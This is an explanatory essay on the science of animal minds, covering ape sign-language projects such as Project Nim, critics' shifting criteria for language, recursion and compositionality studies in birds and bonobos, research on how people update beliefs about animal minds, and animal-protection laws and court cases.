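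Such disputes can last a long time. In 2016 Krupenye and colleagues reported that great apes watching a film looked towards the place where a deceived person would search for an object. Cecilia Heyes replied in *Apes submentalise* (2017) that simpler effects of attention and memory could explain where the apes looked, and the original team answered her that year. Halina (2024), in *Animal Minds*, regards this as a general difficulty, because an animal's behaviour often fits more than one theory of what it is thinking. She endorses "signature testing", in which researchers look for a pattern of successes, mistakes and limits that only one of the competing theories predicts, and would add evidence from neuroscience. The Ngamba team is now repeating its experiments with capuchins, baboons, macaques and human children. If the children fail on the same problems as the chimpanzees, that will be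 harder to explain away than another success.

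## Teaching language to apes, and the criteria for language that followed

In the 1960s, during a dispute about how children learn to talk, several American psychologists set out to teach language to apes. B. F. Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* (1957) treated speech as behaviour shaped by rewards, so a child who says "milk" and gets milk will say it again. The linguist Noam Chomsky replied in a 1959 review that rewards could not explain how people produce and understand new sentences. He later argued that children master a complicated grammar quickly, and from patchy examples, because humans alone are born equipped to do so.

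Teaching language to apes seemed like a way to test Skinner's view against Chomsky's. If Skinner was right, a chimpanzee might learn a language with a good enough teacher, which Chomsky's view ruled out. But a failure would have settled less than a success, because one chimpanzee that used grammar would have refuted the claim that only humans can learn language, whereas a chimpanzee that failed might just have had a bad teacher.

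Researchers teaching language to apes also had to decide what would count as success. In 1960 the American linguist Charles Hockett published a list of thirteen "design features" of language. They include semanticity (signals stand for things), arbitrariness (signals need not resemble what they stand for), displacement (speakers can refer to what is distant or past), productivity (speakers can say things nobody has said before) and traditional transmission (the young learn the system from others). Another feature, duality of patterning, means that a small stock of meaningless sounds makes up all the words, as the same three sounds make up "tip" and "pit". On this view a species could have some features without the rest. Hockett credited honeybees with displacement because their dances refer to flowers that are out of sight. However, the first feature on his list was the use of voice and ear,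 which would exclude deaf people who sign.

### Washoe, Sarah, Lana and Alex

Earlier experimenters had tried to teach apes to speak. Keith and Cathy Hayes raised a chimpanzee named Viki at home from 1947, and Hale (2012) reports in *The Last Distinction?* that after seven years of training she could say four breathy words: "mama", "papa", "cup" and "up". Most researchers blamed the ape's vocal tract. A 2024 study, *Chimpanzee utterances refute purported missing links for novel vocalizations and syllabic speech*, blames the experimenters instead and argues that great apes can produce human words.

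In 1966 Allen and Beatrix Gardner of the University of Nevada, Reno, tried teaching a chimpanzee to sign instead of speak. They kept the infant, Washoe, in a trailer in their back yard and used only American Sign Language (ASL) around her. At first they followed Skinner's method, waiting for her to make a movement that resembled a sign and then rewarding it, but she learned only one sign that way, "funny". Later she learned most of her signs by watching people. The Gardners counted a sign only when three observers had independently seen her use it correctly and unprompted, and she had then used it every day for fifteen days. By 1970 she had 132 signs, according to Hale. *Meet Tatu and Loulis* (Kovac, 2026) puts her eventual total at 245.

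Washoe also combined signs. When Roger Fouts, who worked with her for most of her life, showed her a swan and asked what it was, she signed "water" and "bird". The psychologist Roger Brown had compared the first reports of her combinations to a seismometer on the moon that starts tapping out SOS. Herbert Terrace, a Columbia University psychologist who was by then the field's best-known critic, quoted the remark in *In the Beginning Was the "Name"* (1985).

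David Premack, at Santa Barbara, broke language into parts and taught them to his chimpanzee Sarah one at a time, using plastic chips that stood for words, rather than immersing her in conversation. Scientific American's *Teaching Language to an Ape* put her vocabulary at about 130 words. According to *Evidence of Grammatical Knowledge in Apes*, the chip for "apple" was blue, but when Premack asked her the colour of "apple", she chose the chip for "red". She seems to have been thinking of the fruit rather than the chip. She could also obey "Sarah insert apple pail banana dish" by putting the apple in the pail and the banana in the dish, even though "pail" and "banana" were next to each other in the sentence.

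In *What Might Be Learned from Studying Language in the Chimpanzee?*, Terrace and Bever pointed out that the tests gave Sarah a lot of help with what looks like grammar. Each session had about twenty problems, all of one type and often with only two possible answers. If every instruction in a session began "Sarah insert", she could ignore the first two chips. When someone who did not know what the chips meant tested her, her scores fell but stayed above chance.

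Duane Rumbaugh tried to remove human cues by having a chimpanzee named Lana communicate with a computer. She pressed keys marked with abstract symbols, called lexigrams, in a fixed order such as "Please machine give M & M". Thompson and Church later analysed about 14,000 of her combinations and concluded that six stock sequences accounted for almost all of them. Lana picked a sequence to suit the situation, such as whether there was food in the machine, and usually put the name of what she wanted at the end. Terrace compared this to a person entering digits at a cash machine, who is not composing a sentence that means "please machine give cash". Rumbaugh and a colleague replied that her later strings were too varied for such a simple explanation, but only 58 percent of the 881 they analysed were well formed.

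Irene Pepperberg chose an animal that could speak, a grey parrot named Alex. He learned by watching one person hold up an object and ask another about it. *A Review of the Model/Rival (M/R) Technique for Training Interspecies Communication* explains that the reward for a correct name was the object itself, which linked the word directly to the thing. Alex learned to label objects, materials, colours and shapes. According to *Nonhuman and Nonhuman-Human Communication*, he also understood number, relative size, and "colour" and "shape" as categories, and he used the labels he knew to ask for new ones.

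### Project Nim

Terrace began his own project in 1973, hoping for a positive result. He named his chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky, after Chomsky, and told Columbia Magazine (*Hanging from the Language Tree*) that he had fantasized about becoming Dr Doolittle. *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (Terrace, Petitto and colleagues, 1979) gives the full account. Nim came to New York from Oklahoma at two weeks old and lived with a family in Manhattan for 21 months. He then moved to a large house in the Bronx, and teachers drove him to a classroom at Columbia three to five times a week. They taught him by shaping his hands into signs, and during lessons they whispered into a cassette recorder which signs he made and whether he made them unprompted. A sign counted once three observers had independently reported it and Nim had made it spontaneously on five consecutive days. By September 1977, 125 signs had met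 these criteria.

The project's great strength was its records, which preserved the order of Nim's signs. The Gardners had mostly reported Washoe's combinations without their order, so "more tickle" and "tickle more" counted as the same and nobody could check them for grammar. Between Nim's 18th and 35th months, his teachers logged more than 19,000 combinations, of 5,235 different kinds.

Nim put a verb before "me" or "Nim" 788 times and after one of those signs only 158 times. A chimpanzee might do that without any grammar if he liked to sign "me" last. So the team calculated how often each kind of pair would occur if Nim had only such habits, by multiplying the frequency of each type of sign in first place by the frequency of the other in second place. The predictions had almost no correlation with what he did (0.0036 across 124 pairs), which at first suggested that his two-sign combinations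 had some structure.

Nim's longer combinations were less promising. Over the last 19 months of the project, his vocabulary nearly tripled, but his average utterance stayed between 1.1 and 1.6 signs long. As children learn to speak, their sentences get longer and convey more information. Nim's most common pair was "play me" and his most common triple was "play me Nim", which adds no information. His longest utterance was sixteen signs; it began "give orange me give eat orange" and continued similarly.

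After Nim went back to Oklahoma, Terrace watched the videotapes in slow motion and for the first time paid attention to the teachers. His team transcribed three and a half hours of tape from nine sessions and found that 87 percent of Nim's utterances directly followed something a teacher had signed. Of those, 39 percent repeated some or all of the teacher's signs and added none. Only 7 percent of his utterances built on what the teacher had signed, compared with 21 percent for children at a similar stage. He also signed at the same time as his teacher in 71 percent of the utterances examined, usually because he started while the teacher was still signing. Neither his teachers nor the fluent signers who observed him had noticed how much he depended on the teachers.

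Repetitions made up 18 percent of everything said by the hearing children in the comparison. Nim's 39 percent is a share of only what he signed straight after a teacher. As a share of everything he signed, his rate is about 34 percent, still nearly double the children's.

Terrace and colleagues then looked at films of other apes. In one film, each of Washoe's 35 combinations followed a prompt or a similar utterance from her teacher. She signed "baby in my drink" after the teacher pointed first to a doll and then to a cup, though admirers had taken the phrase for a description of the doll in the cup. When she signed "water bird" at the sight of a swan, she might have been naming the water and then the bird. The team concluded that apes can learn many separate symbols, but that nobody had shown they could make a sentence.

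Some retellings go further than the 1979 figures support. Columbia Magazine, for example, says Terrace found that Nim "had never spontaneously signed". But repetitions and expansions made up less than half of Nim's utterances that followed a teacher's, and the rest, by the team's definitions, contained none of the teacher's signs. Nim often chose his own signs, but the team found no good reason to regard his utterances as sentences.

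### Replies to Terrace

Critics objected that Terrace had compared Nim, who signed, with children who spoke. Signers can leave out much that English requires, and may repeat a sign for emphasis where a speaker would raise her voice, so strings like Nim's look less strange when compared with those of deaf children. The objection is fair for the figures on imitation, which came from hearing children. But the team's comparison of utterance length included three deaf children, whose utterances did grow longer, and its evidence on interruptions included a deaf 13-month-old who almost never interrupted her mother.

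Francine Patterson, who taught signs to the gorilla Koko, disputed the idea that young children don't interrupt. In a letter that The New York Review of Books printed in April 1981, she quoted the psychologist Katherine Nelson, who said that they do and that imitation helps them learn words. Patterson also classified 40 percent of Koko's utterances as spontaneous.

Critics had a stronger case against the way Nim was taught. Over 46 months he had 60 temporary volunteer teachers, few of them proficient in sign, and the changes upset him more as he grew older. Terrace's team acknowledged these problems and ended the project because it could not afford a qualified permanent staff. Hale describes the classroom as small, windowless and bare, and reports that Nim learned to sign "dirty", his request for the toilet, to leave the room. His teachers also used food to reward signs that had nothing to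 do with food. Pepperberg thought this weakened the link between a sign and its meaning, a mistake her own method with Alex avoided.

These are good reasons to think that another chimpanzee might have done better, but they are not evidence that one did. Anyone who wanted to rebut Terrace had to publish unedited recordings of an ape combining signs without prompting, and by 1985 he knew of only one attempt. Lyn Miles reported that 37 percent of the utterances of an orangutan named Chantek were spontaneous, but she had not yet looked for grammar in them.

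Terrace had wanted Nim to succeed, so he does not belong with people who refuse to credit animals with anything. When Nim was 22 months old and knew about 30 signs, Terrace and Bever said they would be convinced by many lengthy sequences used systematically to describe, deceive and contrast. Patterson suspected that Bever had made up his mind in advance, because he had already written that we learned "literally, nothing" about language from the chimpanzee studies. Even if she was right, anyone could check the team's count against the tapes. In dismissing Nim's performance, the team kept the old criterion and said where he fell short of it.

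### The successive demands

Pepperberg recalls that once animals could use symbols for objects, critics wanted symbols for verbs, then phrases, and then proof of complex reasoning with the symbols. In Pepperberg's paraphrase, Fouts complained in 1974 that language seemed to be defined as whatever apes didn't have.

He had a point, but it does not apply to the demand for novel sentences. The psychologist Euan Macphail held that without them, nothing the apes had learned raised them above other species, as *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* recounts. Chomsky had already made novelty central to his case against Skinner in 1959, and Hockett had listed productivity as a feature of language in 1960, before anyone had taught Washoe a sign. The demand is also reasonable, because a speaker who can only repeat known strings can say only a fixed number of things. It came to seem like a late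 addition because apes had met the easier demands first.

Animals have come closest to meeting the grammar criterion as listeners. Louis Herman's dolphins could carry out new five-part instructions, such as taking the hoop on the right to the frisbee on the surface. The bonobo Kanzi learned lexigrams as an infant while Sue Savage-Rumbaugh was trying, without much success, to teach them to his adoptive mother. When he was nine, she sat behind a one-way mirror and gave him 660 new spoken requests, each once. Semioticon's *Kanzi vs Descartes* reports that he complied with 72 percent, while a girl of two and a half complied with 66 percent. Many such requests are easy to guess from the words alone. For example, one that mentions a turtle and lettuce probably means giving the lettuce to the turtle. Requests that make equal sense with two nouns swapped are harder, and *Evidence of Grammatical Knowledge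 in Apes* treats Kanzi's performance on those as a sign of some grammar.

Other demands evaded the question. In the same issue as Patterson's letter, the anthropologist S. L. Washburn argued that "language" should mean speech, and that applying the word to gestures was misleading. Under that rule, no signing ape could qualify, however skilled, and neither could a deaf child. Washburn's only answer was that deaf people can spell and read, which small children cannot do in any language. Martin Gardner, a sceptic about Koko, called Washburn's letter a mix of "obviosities and irrelevancies", because he thought the real question was whether an ape could grasp simple syntax.

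Terrace's own later position is harder to classify. In 1976 he and Bever credited Sarah with discovering that things can have a name. By 1985 he thought researchers on both sides had made too much of grammar and that naming was at least as important. In 2019 he told Cantor, for *Project Nim Revisited*, that chimpanzees cannot learn language because they cannot learn that things have names. On its face, this replaces one criterion with another and takes back the earlier concession. But Terrace now used "name" in a stricter sense, to mean a word that someone uses to share attention to a thing and not merely to get it. He and Bever had already drawn that contrast in 1976, when they noted that Lana asked for the name of a box to get the candy inside, while a child will keep asking "what that?" for no reward.

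The stricter sense repaired the criterion, because it changes how we understand children, who point things out to their parents before they can talk. An animal could also meet it. According to Semioticon, Kanzi used his keyboard to comment as well as to request. If observers have read him correctly, this is the kind of evidence that would count against Terrace.

### The conference of 1980

In May 1980 the New York Academy of Sciences held a conference on the "Clever Hans phenomenon", named after the horse that took its answers from its questioners' posture. Thomas Sebeok, a semiotician at Indiana University, organised it with the psychologist Robert Rosenthal. Sebeok and his wife, Jean Umiker-Sebeok, had written a manuscript that attributed the ape results to unconscious cueing, and had sent it to the Rumbaughs before the conference.

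*The Clever Hans Phenomenon Conference* (Fowler, 1980) is a hostile account of what followed. Savage-Rumbaugh told the audience that Sebeok had refused to view an unedited videotape of two chimpanzees, Sherman and Austin, using symbols to exchange food with no human present. She said he had objected to the camera angle without knowing where the camera was. When another speaker asked how scientists should treat a report of a flying elephant, Sebeok began calling the elephant "Rumbaugh" instead of Dumbo. The magician James Randi, who spoke last, said yes when asked whether the ape researchers were committing fraud, then admitted that he had neither read the studies nor seen the films.

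Sebeok sorted the experiments into outright fraud, self-deception and Terrace's work. In a letter later that year, Umiker-Sebeok and Sebeok called the search for language-like abilities in apes a will-o'-the-wisp. Savage-Rumbaugh later wrote, in a passage that Hale quotes, that after the conference and Terrace's paper it became hard even to get articles reviewed, and that money for most of the major projects "virtually dried up". Most laboratories gave up on language and instead studied number, categories and reasoning, using the symbols their animals had learned.

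*What's in a Label?*, a historian's paper from July 2026, stresses how odd it was for Sebeok to say that the research had never been science, rather than that it was bad science. Government agencies and foundations had put millions of dollars into it, and peer-reviewed journals had published it. In the historian's reading, the dismissal let Sebeok sidestep the questions the research had raised. No experiment can answer such a dismissal, but the suspicion of cueing was testable, and the tape of Sherman and Austin was one way to test it.

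The conference was only one cause of the damage. Terrace's paper had appeared six months earlier and given sponsors a respectable reason for doubt. The Rumbaughs also hurt their colleagues by arguing that only their own computer system avoided the problem. After 1980 hardly anyone could get money for the obvious next experiment, which was to raise an ape among fluent signers and film it continuously. The sceptics had shown that the existing evidence for sentences was weak, but what a well-taught ape could learn remained unknown, mainly because funders had stopped supporting the research.

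Some work continued with the animals already in captivity. Washoe adopted an infant, Loulis, and Fouts's team avoided signing in front of him. Kovac reports that Loulis still learned signs from Washoe, who sometimes shaped his hands as people had once shaped hers, and that he now uses 78 signs. This partly meets Hockett's criterion of traditional transmission.

### Recursion

In 2002 Marc Hauser, Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch proposed a much narrower claim in the journal *Science*. They granted that other animals share many of the abilities language requires, but suggested that the only part peculiar to humans and to language might be recursion, the ability to put a phrase inside another phrase of the same kind. "The cat ran" can become "the cat the dog chased ran", and no rule of grammar limits how many times this can be done. This was a fair redefinition because they stated it before any animal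 had passed a test of it, it would explain how finite means yield endless sentences, and they urged biologists to look for recursion in animals, for instance in navigation.

In 2006 Timothy Gentner and colleagues built artificial songs from two kinds of starling sound, rattles (A) and warbles (B). Some songs alternated the sounds, as in ABAB. Others followed the pattern AABB, which you can make by putting one AB pair inside another. Nine of eleven starlings learned to tell the two patterns apart after 10,000 to 50,000 trials, and they could still do so when the team used new rattles and warbles or longer strings.

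Critics pointed out that a bird could recognise AABB by checking that there were as many warbles as rattles. To understand "the cat the dog chased ran", a listener must connect the cat with the running and the dog with the chasing, not just count the nouns and verbs. In 2009 Caroline van Heijningen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with zebra finches, then switched to kinds of sounds the birds had never heard. Seven of the eight birds failed with the new sounds, and the eighth had learned something more abstract, but further tests showed that a rule simpler than recursion could explain its choices too.

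Later experimenters therefore tested for the connections themselves. In 2022 Diana Liao and colleagues trained two crows to peck at brackets in nested order, as in { ( ) }, and then tested them on combinations of brackets they had not been trained on. The crows produced nested sequences in about 40 percent of trials, roughly the same rate as young children in an earlier study and a higher rate than monkeys. Arnaud Rey and Joël Fagot replied that learned associations between particular brackets might be enough to explain the result. The experiments have improved because the sceptics in this dispute have kept to one criterion and specified what result would satisfy them.

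Evidence from humans also complicates the claim about recursion. In 2005 the linguist Daniel Everett reported that Pirahã, an Amazonian language, has no embedded sentences, though other linguists dispute this. If he is right, not every language uses recursion, although Pirahã speakers could still have the capacity for it. English speakers also struggle to follow more than two or three clauses nested inside one another, so an animal that managed two levels would come close to what people usually do.

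### Calls that combine in the wild

Compositionality, a more modest property than recursion, means that the meaning of a combination depends on the meanings of its parts. Linguists call it trivial when the meanings add together, as in "Belgian baker," which describes someone who is Belgian and a baker. They call it nontrivial when one part modifies the other, as in "bad baker," where "bad" applies only to the baking and the baker may be a good person. Some researchers had suggested that animals have only the trivial kind.

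Among birds, Japanese tits had supplied the clearest case. In 2016 Toshitaka Suzuki and colleagues played them a call that makes them scan for danger, followed by one that makes them approach, and the birds did both. When the team reversed the order, the birds mostly did not. In 2021 *Overlooked evidence for semantic compositionality and signal reduction in wild chimpanzees* reported that data on wild apes were lacking, and that a decade of argument over two species of monkey had led to no firm conclusion.

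In April 2025 Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend published a study of wild bonobos at Kokolopori, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They made 700 recordings of calls and noted more than 300 features of the situation for each one, such as what the caller was doing and what happened next. They then mapped the calls using a method from computational linguistics that places words close together if they occur in similar contexts. They compared the position of each combination of calls with the positions of its parts to judge whether its meaning derived from the meanings of those parts. Four combinations met this test, and in three of them the meanings combined in a nontrivial way.

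Nontrivial compositionality had been a fair criterion for distinguishing human language, and the bonobos met it in their own calls, with no teacher who could have prompted them. Unlike Suzuki, the bonobo team did not test the meanings it inferred from context by playing the combinations back to see how listeners would respond. *Aping Language*, a sceptical history from 2021, suggests that such findings may appeal to people partly because they now like to hear that animals resemble them. Catherine Crockford, who studies how wild chimpanzees combine their calls, accepts that the calls carry meaning but told Kovac that it is "still very hard to know how that relates to meaning in humans".

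## How the public and lawmakers responded to evidence of animal minds

Scientists who doubt a report about an animal can run another experiment, but most other people only hear the result, perhaps in a headline or a documentary, and have to decide how much to change their minds. It is hard to say whether they change them enough, because specialists still disagree about what many animals can do. In *Changing minds about minds*, Leach, Sutton and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by asking whether people adjust their beliefs as much as the evidence they are given warrants.

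Five studies included 2,417 people in Britain. In the basic version, participants rated how sure they were that pigs have each of 16 capacities, such as empathy, planning and tool use, from 0 (certainly not) to 100 (certainly). After each rating, they saw a hint that pigs do, or do not, have the capacity. They knew that hints were right two times in three. Later they rated all 16 capacities again without seeing their first answers.

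Bayes' theorem gives the size of change that a hint deserves. Suppose someone is 60 percent sure that pigs feel empathy and then gets a positive hint:

(0.60 × 2/3) / (0.60 × 2/3 + 0.40 × 1/3) = 0.75

Suppose this person rates 100 statements at 60, and 60 of them are true and 40 false. Hints that are right two times in three will be positive for 40 of the true statements and about 13 of the false ones, so 40 of the 53 positive hints are correct, or 75 percent. Someone who moves only from 60 to 65 is therefore ten points too low and underestimates the pig. By the same arithmetic, a negative hint should lower the rating from 60 to about 43, so a drop to 20 is too large.

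Participants tended to make both mistakes. Meat-eaters' beliefs moved 0.10 standard deviations less than the benchmark after positive hints and 0.20 more after negative ones. The team had expected the opposite errors from vegetarians and vegans, who started out more convinced that pigs have these capacities (an average of 68, against 62 for meat-eaters). But their beliefs also moved too little after positive hints (by 0.12) and too much after negative ones (by 0.14), and the difference between the two groups was not significant.

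Disbelief in the positive hints does not seem to explain the bias. In the second study, participants judged 74 percent of the positive hints accurate, compared with 66 percent of the negative ones, yet they still changed their views too little after a positive hint, given how much they trusted it. The third study used real and invented research findings about pigs or dogs. Participants credited dogs with more mind than pigs, but showed much the same bias about both.

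The last study compared animals with humans. Participants read about the "trablans" of a remote Pacific island, who were either surprisingly intelligent animals or surprisingly unintelligent people. After positive hints, participants fell short of the benchmark by 0.19 for the animals and by 0.04 for the humans, though the shortfall for humans was not significant. After negative hints, they overshot it by 0.34 for the animals and 0.18 for the humans. The gap between reactions to positive and negative hints was therefore about two fifths as large for humans as for animals, which suggests that part of the effect has nothing to do with species.

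In a University of Kent announcement, Leach said the work was the first to show that people are too sceptical of animal minds compared with what the evidence warrants. This is true if "the evidence" means the hints given to participants. But the hints were random in most of the studies, and Leach and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no evidence that pigs use sticks to reach food, which they listed as an example of tool use. Participants already accepted that pigs have minds, with an average starting belief above 50, but were slow to credit them with more.

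Forgetting may add to the problem. *Are we smart enough to remember how smart animals are?* (Leach, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) reports nine memory experiments by the same team with 3,162 people. Soon after reading about dogs, meat-eaters remembered more of the evidence that dogs have minds than of the evidence against it, but they showed no such preference for pigs. Vegetarians and vegans showed it for both animals. A week later, both groups had begun to shift towards remembering the evidence against animal minds. When the experimenters induced this kind of bias, participants then rated the animals' minds as less sophisticated.

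### Meat, superiority and death

Psychologists have offered three main explanations for people's reluctance to credit animals with minds. One is self-interest. Most people dislike hurting animals but eat them, a conflict psychologists call the meat paradox. One way to ease this conflict is to decide that the animal doesn't feel or understand much.

Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated two well-known 2012 studies with 959 American meat-eaters. Across 32 animals, people credited less mind to those they were more willing to eat (r = −.45). In the other study, participants saw a cow and a lamb and learned that one was going to another paddock and the other to slaughter. On average, they rated the mental capacities of the animal going to the paddock at 4.81 out of 7 and those of the animal going to slaughter at 4.66,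 a slightly weaker effect (d = 0.30) than in the original (0.40). The experimenters decided at random which animal was going to slaughter, so its fate must have influenced the ratings, though only by about a seventh of a point.

The effect varies between people. Tan, Bastian and Smillie (2024) report in *Meating of the Minds* that reminders of where meat comes from produce stronger denial in people who are more committed to eating it, less open to ideas and experience, or worse at managing their emotions. Hankins, Jenkins and colleagues found in *Diet Predicts Mind and Moral Concern* that vegetarians and vegans credit most categories of animal with more mind than meat-eaters do. But self-interest does not explain why vegetarians made the same errors with the hints, or why British meat-eaters made them about dogs. Self-interest seems to affect how much mind people credit an animal with more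 than how they react to new evidence.

A second explanation is that people want humans to rank above animals. If so, we would expect bias to shrink when the target is human. There is plenty of evidence that people do rank humans higher. Paruzel-Czachura (2024) cites research in which people valued humans above animals even when the humans had equal or lower cognitive capacities. Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but devaluing animals*, report that people with this preference also tend to approve of hierarchy between groups. *Speciesism in everyday language*, a study of which words occur in similar contexts, found that words for humans are more closely associated with words for concern than words for farm or wild animals are. Words for pets did not differ significantly from words for humans in this respect.

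Leach and colleagues measured approval of hierarchy and belief in human priority among their first group of meat-eaters, and neither was related to how people responded to the two kinds of hint. This is a problem for the idea that a belief in superiority causes the bias, since that belief should then predict who misjudges the hints. Leach and colleagues suggest that the bias may be a cultural remnant of the centuries in which people assumed that animals have no minds. That would explain why the bias is so uniform, but their studies did not test this explanation.

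The third explanation is fear of death. According to terror management theory, people cope with knowing they will die by holding on to a worldview that gives life meaning, and reminders that they are animals threaten that worldview because animals plainly die. *I am not an Animal* (Goldenberg, Pyszczynski and colleagues, 2001) reported that people who had been thinking about their own death preferred an essay on how humans differ from animals to one on how they resemble them. The psychologist Lifshin, who studies such defences, compares resistance to animal sentience with earlier resistance to evolution and to the idea that the earth is not the centre of the universe.

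This explanation has the weakest support. Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues (2019) repeated the essay experiment. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, a database of such attempts, lists one replication of the 2001 paper, which failed. *Many Labs 4* (2019) failed to reproduce another classic result of the theory with 2,220 people in 21 laboratories. Rife (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, confirmed with 22 laboratories that experimenters can prompt thoughts of death, but that is only the first step in the theory.

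Fairlamb, Stan and Lovas (2023), in *To Protect or to Kill?*, tested whether reminders of death change attitudes to animals. They showed some participants a T-shirt with a skull made of the word "death" and found little sign that it changed beliefs about human superiority or similarity to animals. In their first study, however, it reduced support for protecting animals among people whose self-esteem did not depend on being good environmentalists. Thoughts of death may therefore strengthen attitudes people already have, without making everyone want to be less like an animal.

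### Likening animals to humans, or humans to animals

An Australian advertising campaign for beef and lamb showed the actor Sam Neill dancing with an orangutan while explaining that humans eat red meat by instinct. The campaign drew attention to what people share with apes, and sales rose. *When Closing the Human–Animal Divide Expands Moral Concern* (Bastian, Costello and colleagues, 2012) starts from this campaign and asks why likeness to animals doesn't always make people kinder to them.

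People show concern for more animals after comparing animals to humans than after comparing humans to animals. The first comparison makes them look for human qualities in animals, such as the capacity to feel pain, while the second makes them start with what they know best and notice how much of it animals lack. In the clearest of the three studies, 109 Canadian students wrote an essay on what makes animals similar to humans, what makes humans similar to animals, or what makes telephones similar to computers. They then marked on a list the animals they felt obliged to show concern for. Students who had compared animals to humans marked 14.6 on average, compared with 10.7 for those who had compared humans to animals and 10.9 for those who had written about telephones. The students who had compared animals to humans also expressed less support for practices such as raising cattle for food.

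So the direction of the comparison mattered. Relative to the telephone essays, likening humans to animals had no measurable effect either way. But all three samples were small, and in the second study the team excluded two people from the humans-like-animals group for marking unusually many animals, which widened the difference the team was looking for. A larger, preregistered study would be useful.

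The same students expressed more concern for mistreated ethnic and religious groups after likening animals to humans than after likening humans to animals, though not significantly more than after writing about telephones. Zhou, Bowie and colleagues (2024), in *Humanizing animals does not reduce blatant dehumanization by children or adults*, found that describing animals as having feelings, intentions and beliefs made both children and adults see them as more like humans, but did not stop participants from likening an outgroup to animals.

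*Solidarity with Animals* reports a modest correlation (r = .27) between seeing animals as similar to humans and feeling moral concern for them. A correlation can't show which causes the other, and in the studies by Leach and colleagues, people who moved further towards believing in pigs' minds showed no more concern for pigs. A public can accept a finding about animals without wanting any law to change.

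### Laws on apes, octopuses and crabs

The first legal changes concerned great apes. In November 1997, 34 years after Jane Goodall published her article on toolmaking at Gombe, the British government announced that it would no longer license experiments on them. It said their cognitive and behavioural qualities made it wrong to treat them as expendable. British laboratories were not using any great apes, so no experiment had to stop.

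Campaigners in New Zealand asked for legal rights for great apes. Parliament instead used the Animal Welfare Act of 1999 to prohibit research on them without official approval, which is available only if the work serves the interests of the animal or its species. In a 2010 directive, the European Union banned most research on great apes, describing them as the species closest to humans, with the most advanced social and behavioural skills. It allowed exceptions for research to conserve the species or address serious threats to human health. European laboratories had already stopped using great apes, but they were still using thousands of monkeys a year, and the directive let them continue.

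The United States took longer, and its officials relied mainly on a different kind of science. In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, concluded that most biomedical research on chimpanzees was unnecessary because other methods would do. It added that the animals' closeness to humans meant that using them needed a stronger justification. In 2013 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, decided to retire more than 300 chimpanzees and keep up to 50 in reserve. In 2015 the government classed captive chimpanzees as endangered, so harmful experiments on them would need a permit. That November the NIH also gave up the reserve, which hardly anyone had asked to use.

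Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 grew out of a dispute over leaving the European Union, whose treaties recognise animals as sentient. In November 2017 members of Parliament voted against carrying that recognition into British law. After an outcry in the press and on social media, ministers promised legislation. The bill they introduced in 2021 covered only vertebrates. The government also commissioned a review of sentience in octopuses, crabs and their relatives from a team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch at the London School of Economics.

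Birch's team reviewed more than 300 studies and judged each group of animals against eight criteria. Four concerned the nervous system and its response to painkillers, and the rest concerned behaviour, such as tending a wound or giving up something valuable to avoid harm. In 2009, Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel reported that hermit crabs given electric shocks inside their shells were more likely to leave if the shell was a kind they liked less. A reflex would not depend on the quality of the shell. In a 2021 study, Robyn Crook found that octopuses avoided a chamber where they had been after an injection of acid, and came to prefer one where the injection site had been numbed with a local anaesthetic.

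The reviewers found very strong evidence of sentience in octopuses and strong evidence in true crabs. Their review changed the bill within months. In November 2021, the government added both groups to it, along with squid, lobsters and their relatives.

But the Act requires very little. It set up a committee that reports on whether ministers have paid proper regard to animals' welfare when making policy, and ministers must reply to its reports in Parliament. When the government announced the extension, it said there would be no direct effect on shellfish catching or restaurants, so cooks could go on boiling lobsters alive. Some of the protection also came before the best evidence, since British law had protected the common octopus in laboratories since 1993, 28 years before Crook's experiment.

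### Happy's case

In 2006, Joshua Plotnik, Frans de Waal and Diana Reiss reported on three elephants they had tested with a large mirror at the Bronx Zoo in New York. One of them, Happy, repeatedly touched a white cross painted on her head, which she could see only in the mirror. In 2018 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American advocacy group that wanted Happy moved to a sanctuary, petitioned a New York court for a writ of habeas corpus on her behalf. The writ is an old remedy for unlawful imprisonment.

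New York's highest court rejected the habeas corpus petition for Happy the elephant in June 2022 by five votes to two. The majority did not dispute that elephants are intelligent and deserve compassion, but held that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings, whatever an animal's abilities. It also warned that a ruling for Happy could disrupt property rights, farming and medical research. The dissenters replied that courts had used the writ before for people the law did not treat as full persons, including enslaved people.

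The majority accepted the scientific evidence about elephants but treated legal standing as a separate question, which it decided by species. A biologist could not use the majority's rule as a criterion of intelligence, because no animal could ever satisfy it. Idaho's legislature also passed a statute that year denying personhood to both animals and artificial intelligence.

Courts elsewhere have disagreed. In 2016 a judge in Mendoza, Argentina, granted habeas corpus to a chimpanzee named Cecilia, who went to a sanctuary in Brazil. In January 2025 Colorado's Supreme Court refused it to five zoo elephants. Researchers still offer such evidence. Bates and Byrne (2025) wrote a *Joint Declaration* on elephant behaviour and intelligence for a case in Pennsylvania.

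### Evidence, sympathy or low cost

The table gives the number of years between a prominent finding and each decision. The choice of starting point is partly arbitrary. For example, no government was waiting for Goodall's finding alone, and a later starting date would shorten the first four intervals.

| Decision | Finding | Years between | Immediate effect on users of the animals |
|---|---|---|---|
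| British policy on great apes, 1997 | Chimpanzee toolmaking, 1963 | 34 | None |
| New Zealand's Animal Welfare Act, 1999 | Same | 36 | Little or none |
| European directive, 2010 | Same | 47 | Little or none |
| End of the NIH chimpanzee reserve, 2015 | Same | 52 | Small, as demand had nearly gone |
| UK Sentience Act, crabs, 2022 | Hermit crab experiment, 2009 | 13 | None directly |
| UK Sentience Act, octopuses, 2022 | Octopus experiment, 2021 | 1 | None directly |
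| Happy's petition, 2022 | Mirror test, 2006 | 16 | None, as the petition failed |

Evidence alone does not easily explain the delay for chimpanzees, or why crabs are treated differently in policy documents and in kitchens. Public sympathy explains more, since it helped the apes and produced the promise of a sentience law. One contributor to Issues in Science and Technology's *The Evolving View of Animal Minds* argues that sympathy came before the science, because concern about animals led researchers to take their minds seriously. But sympathy does not explain why the Act covers crabs, which have few admirers and were included mostly because of Birch's review.

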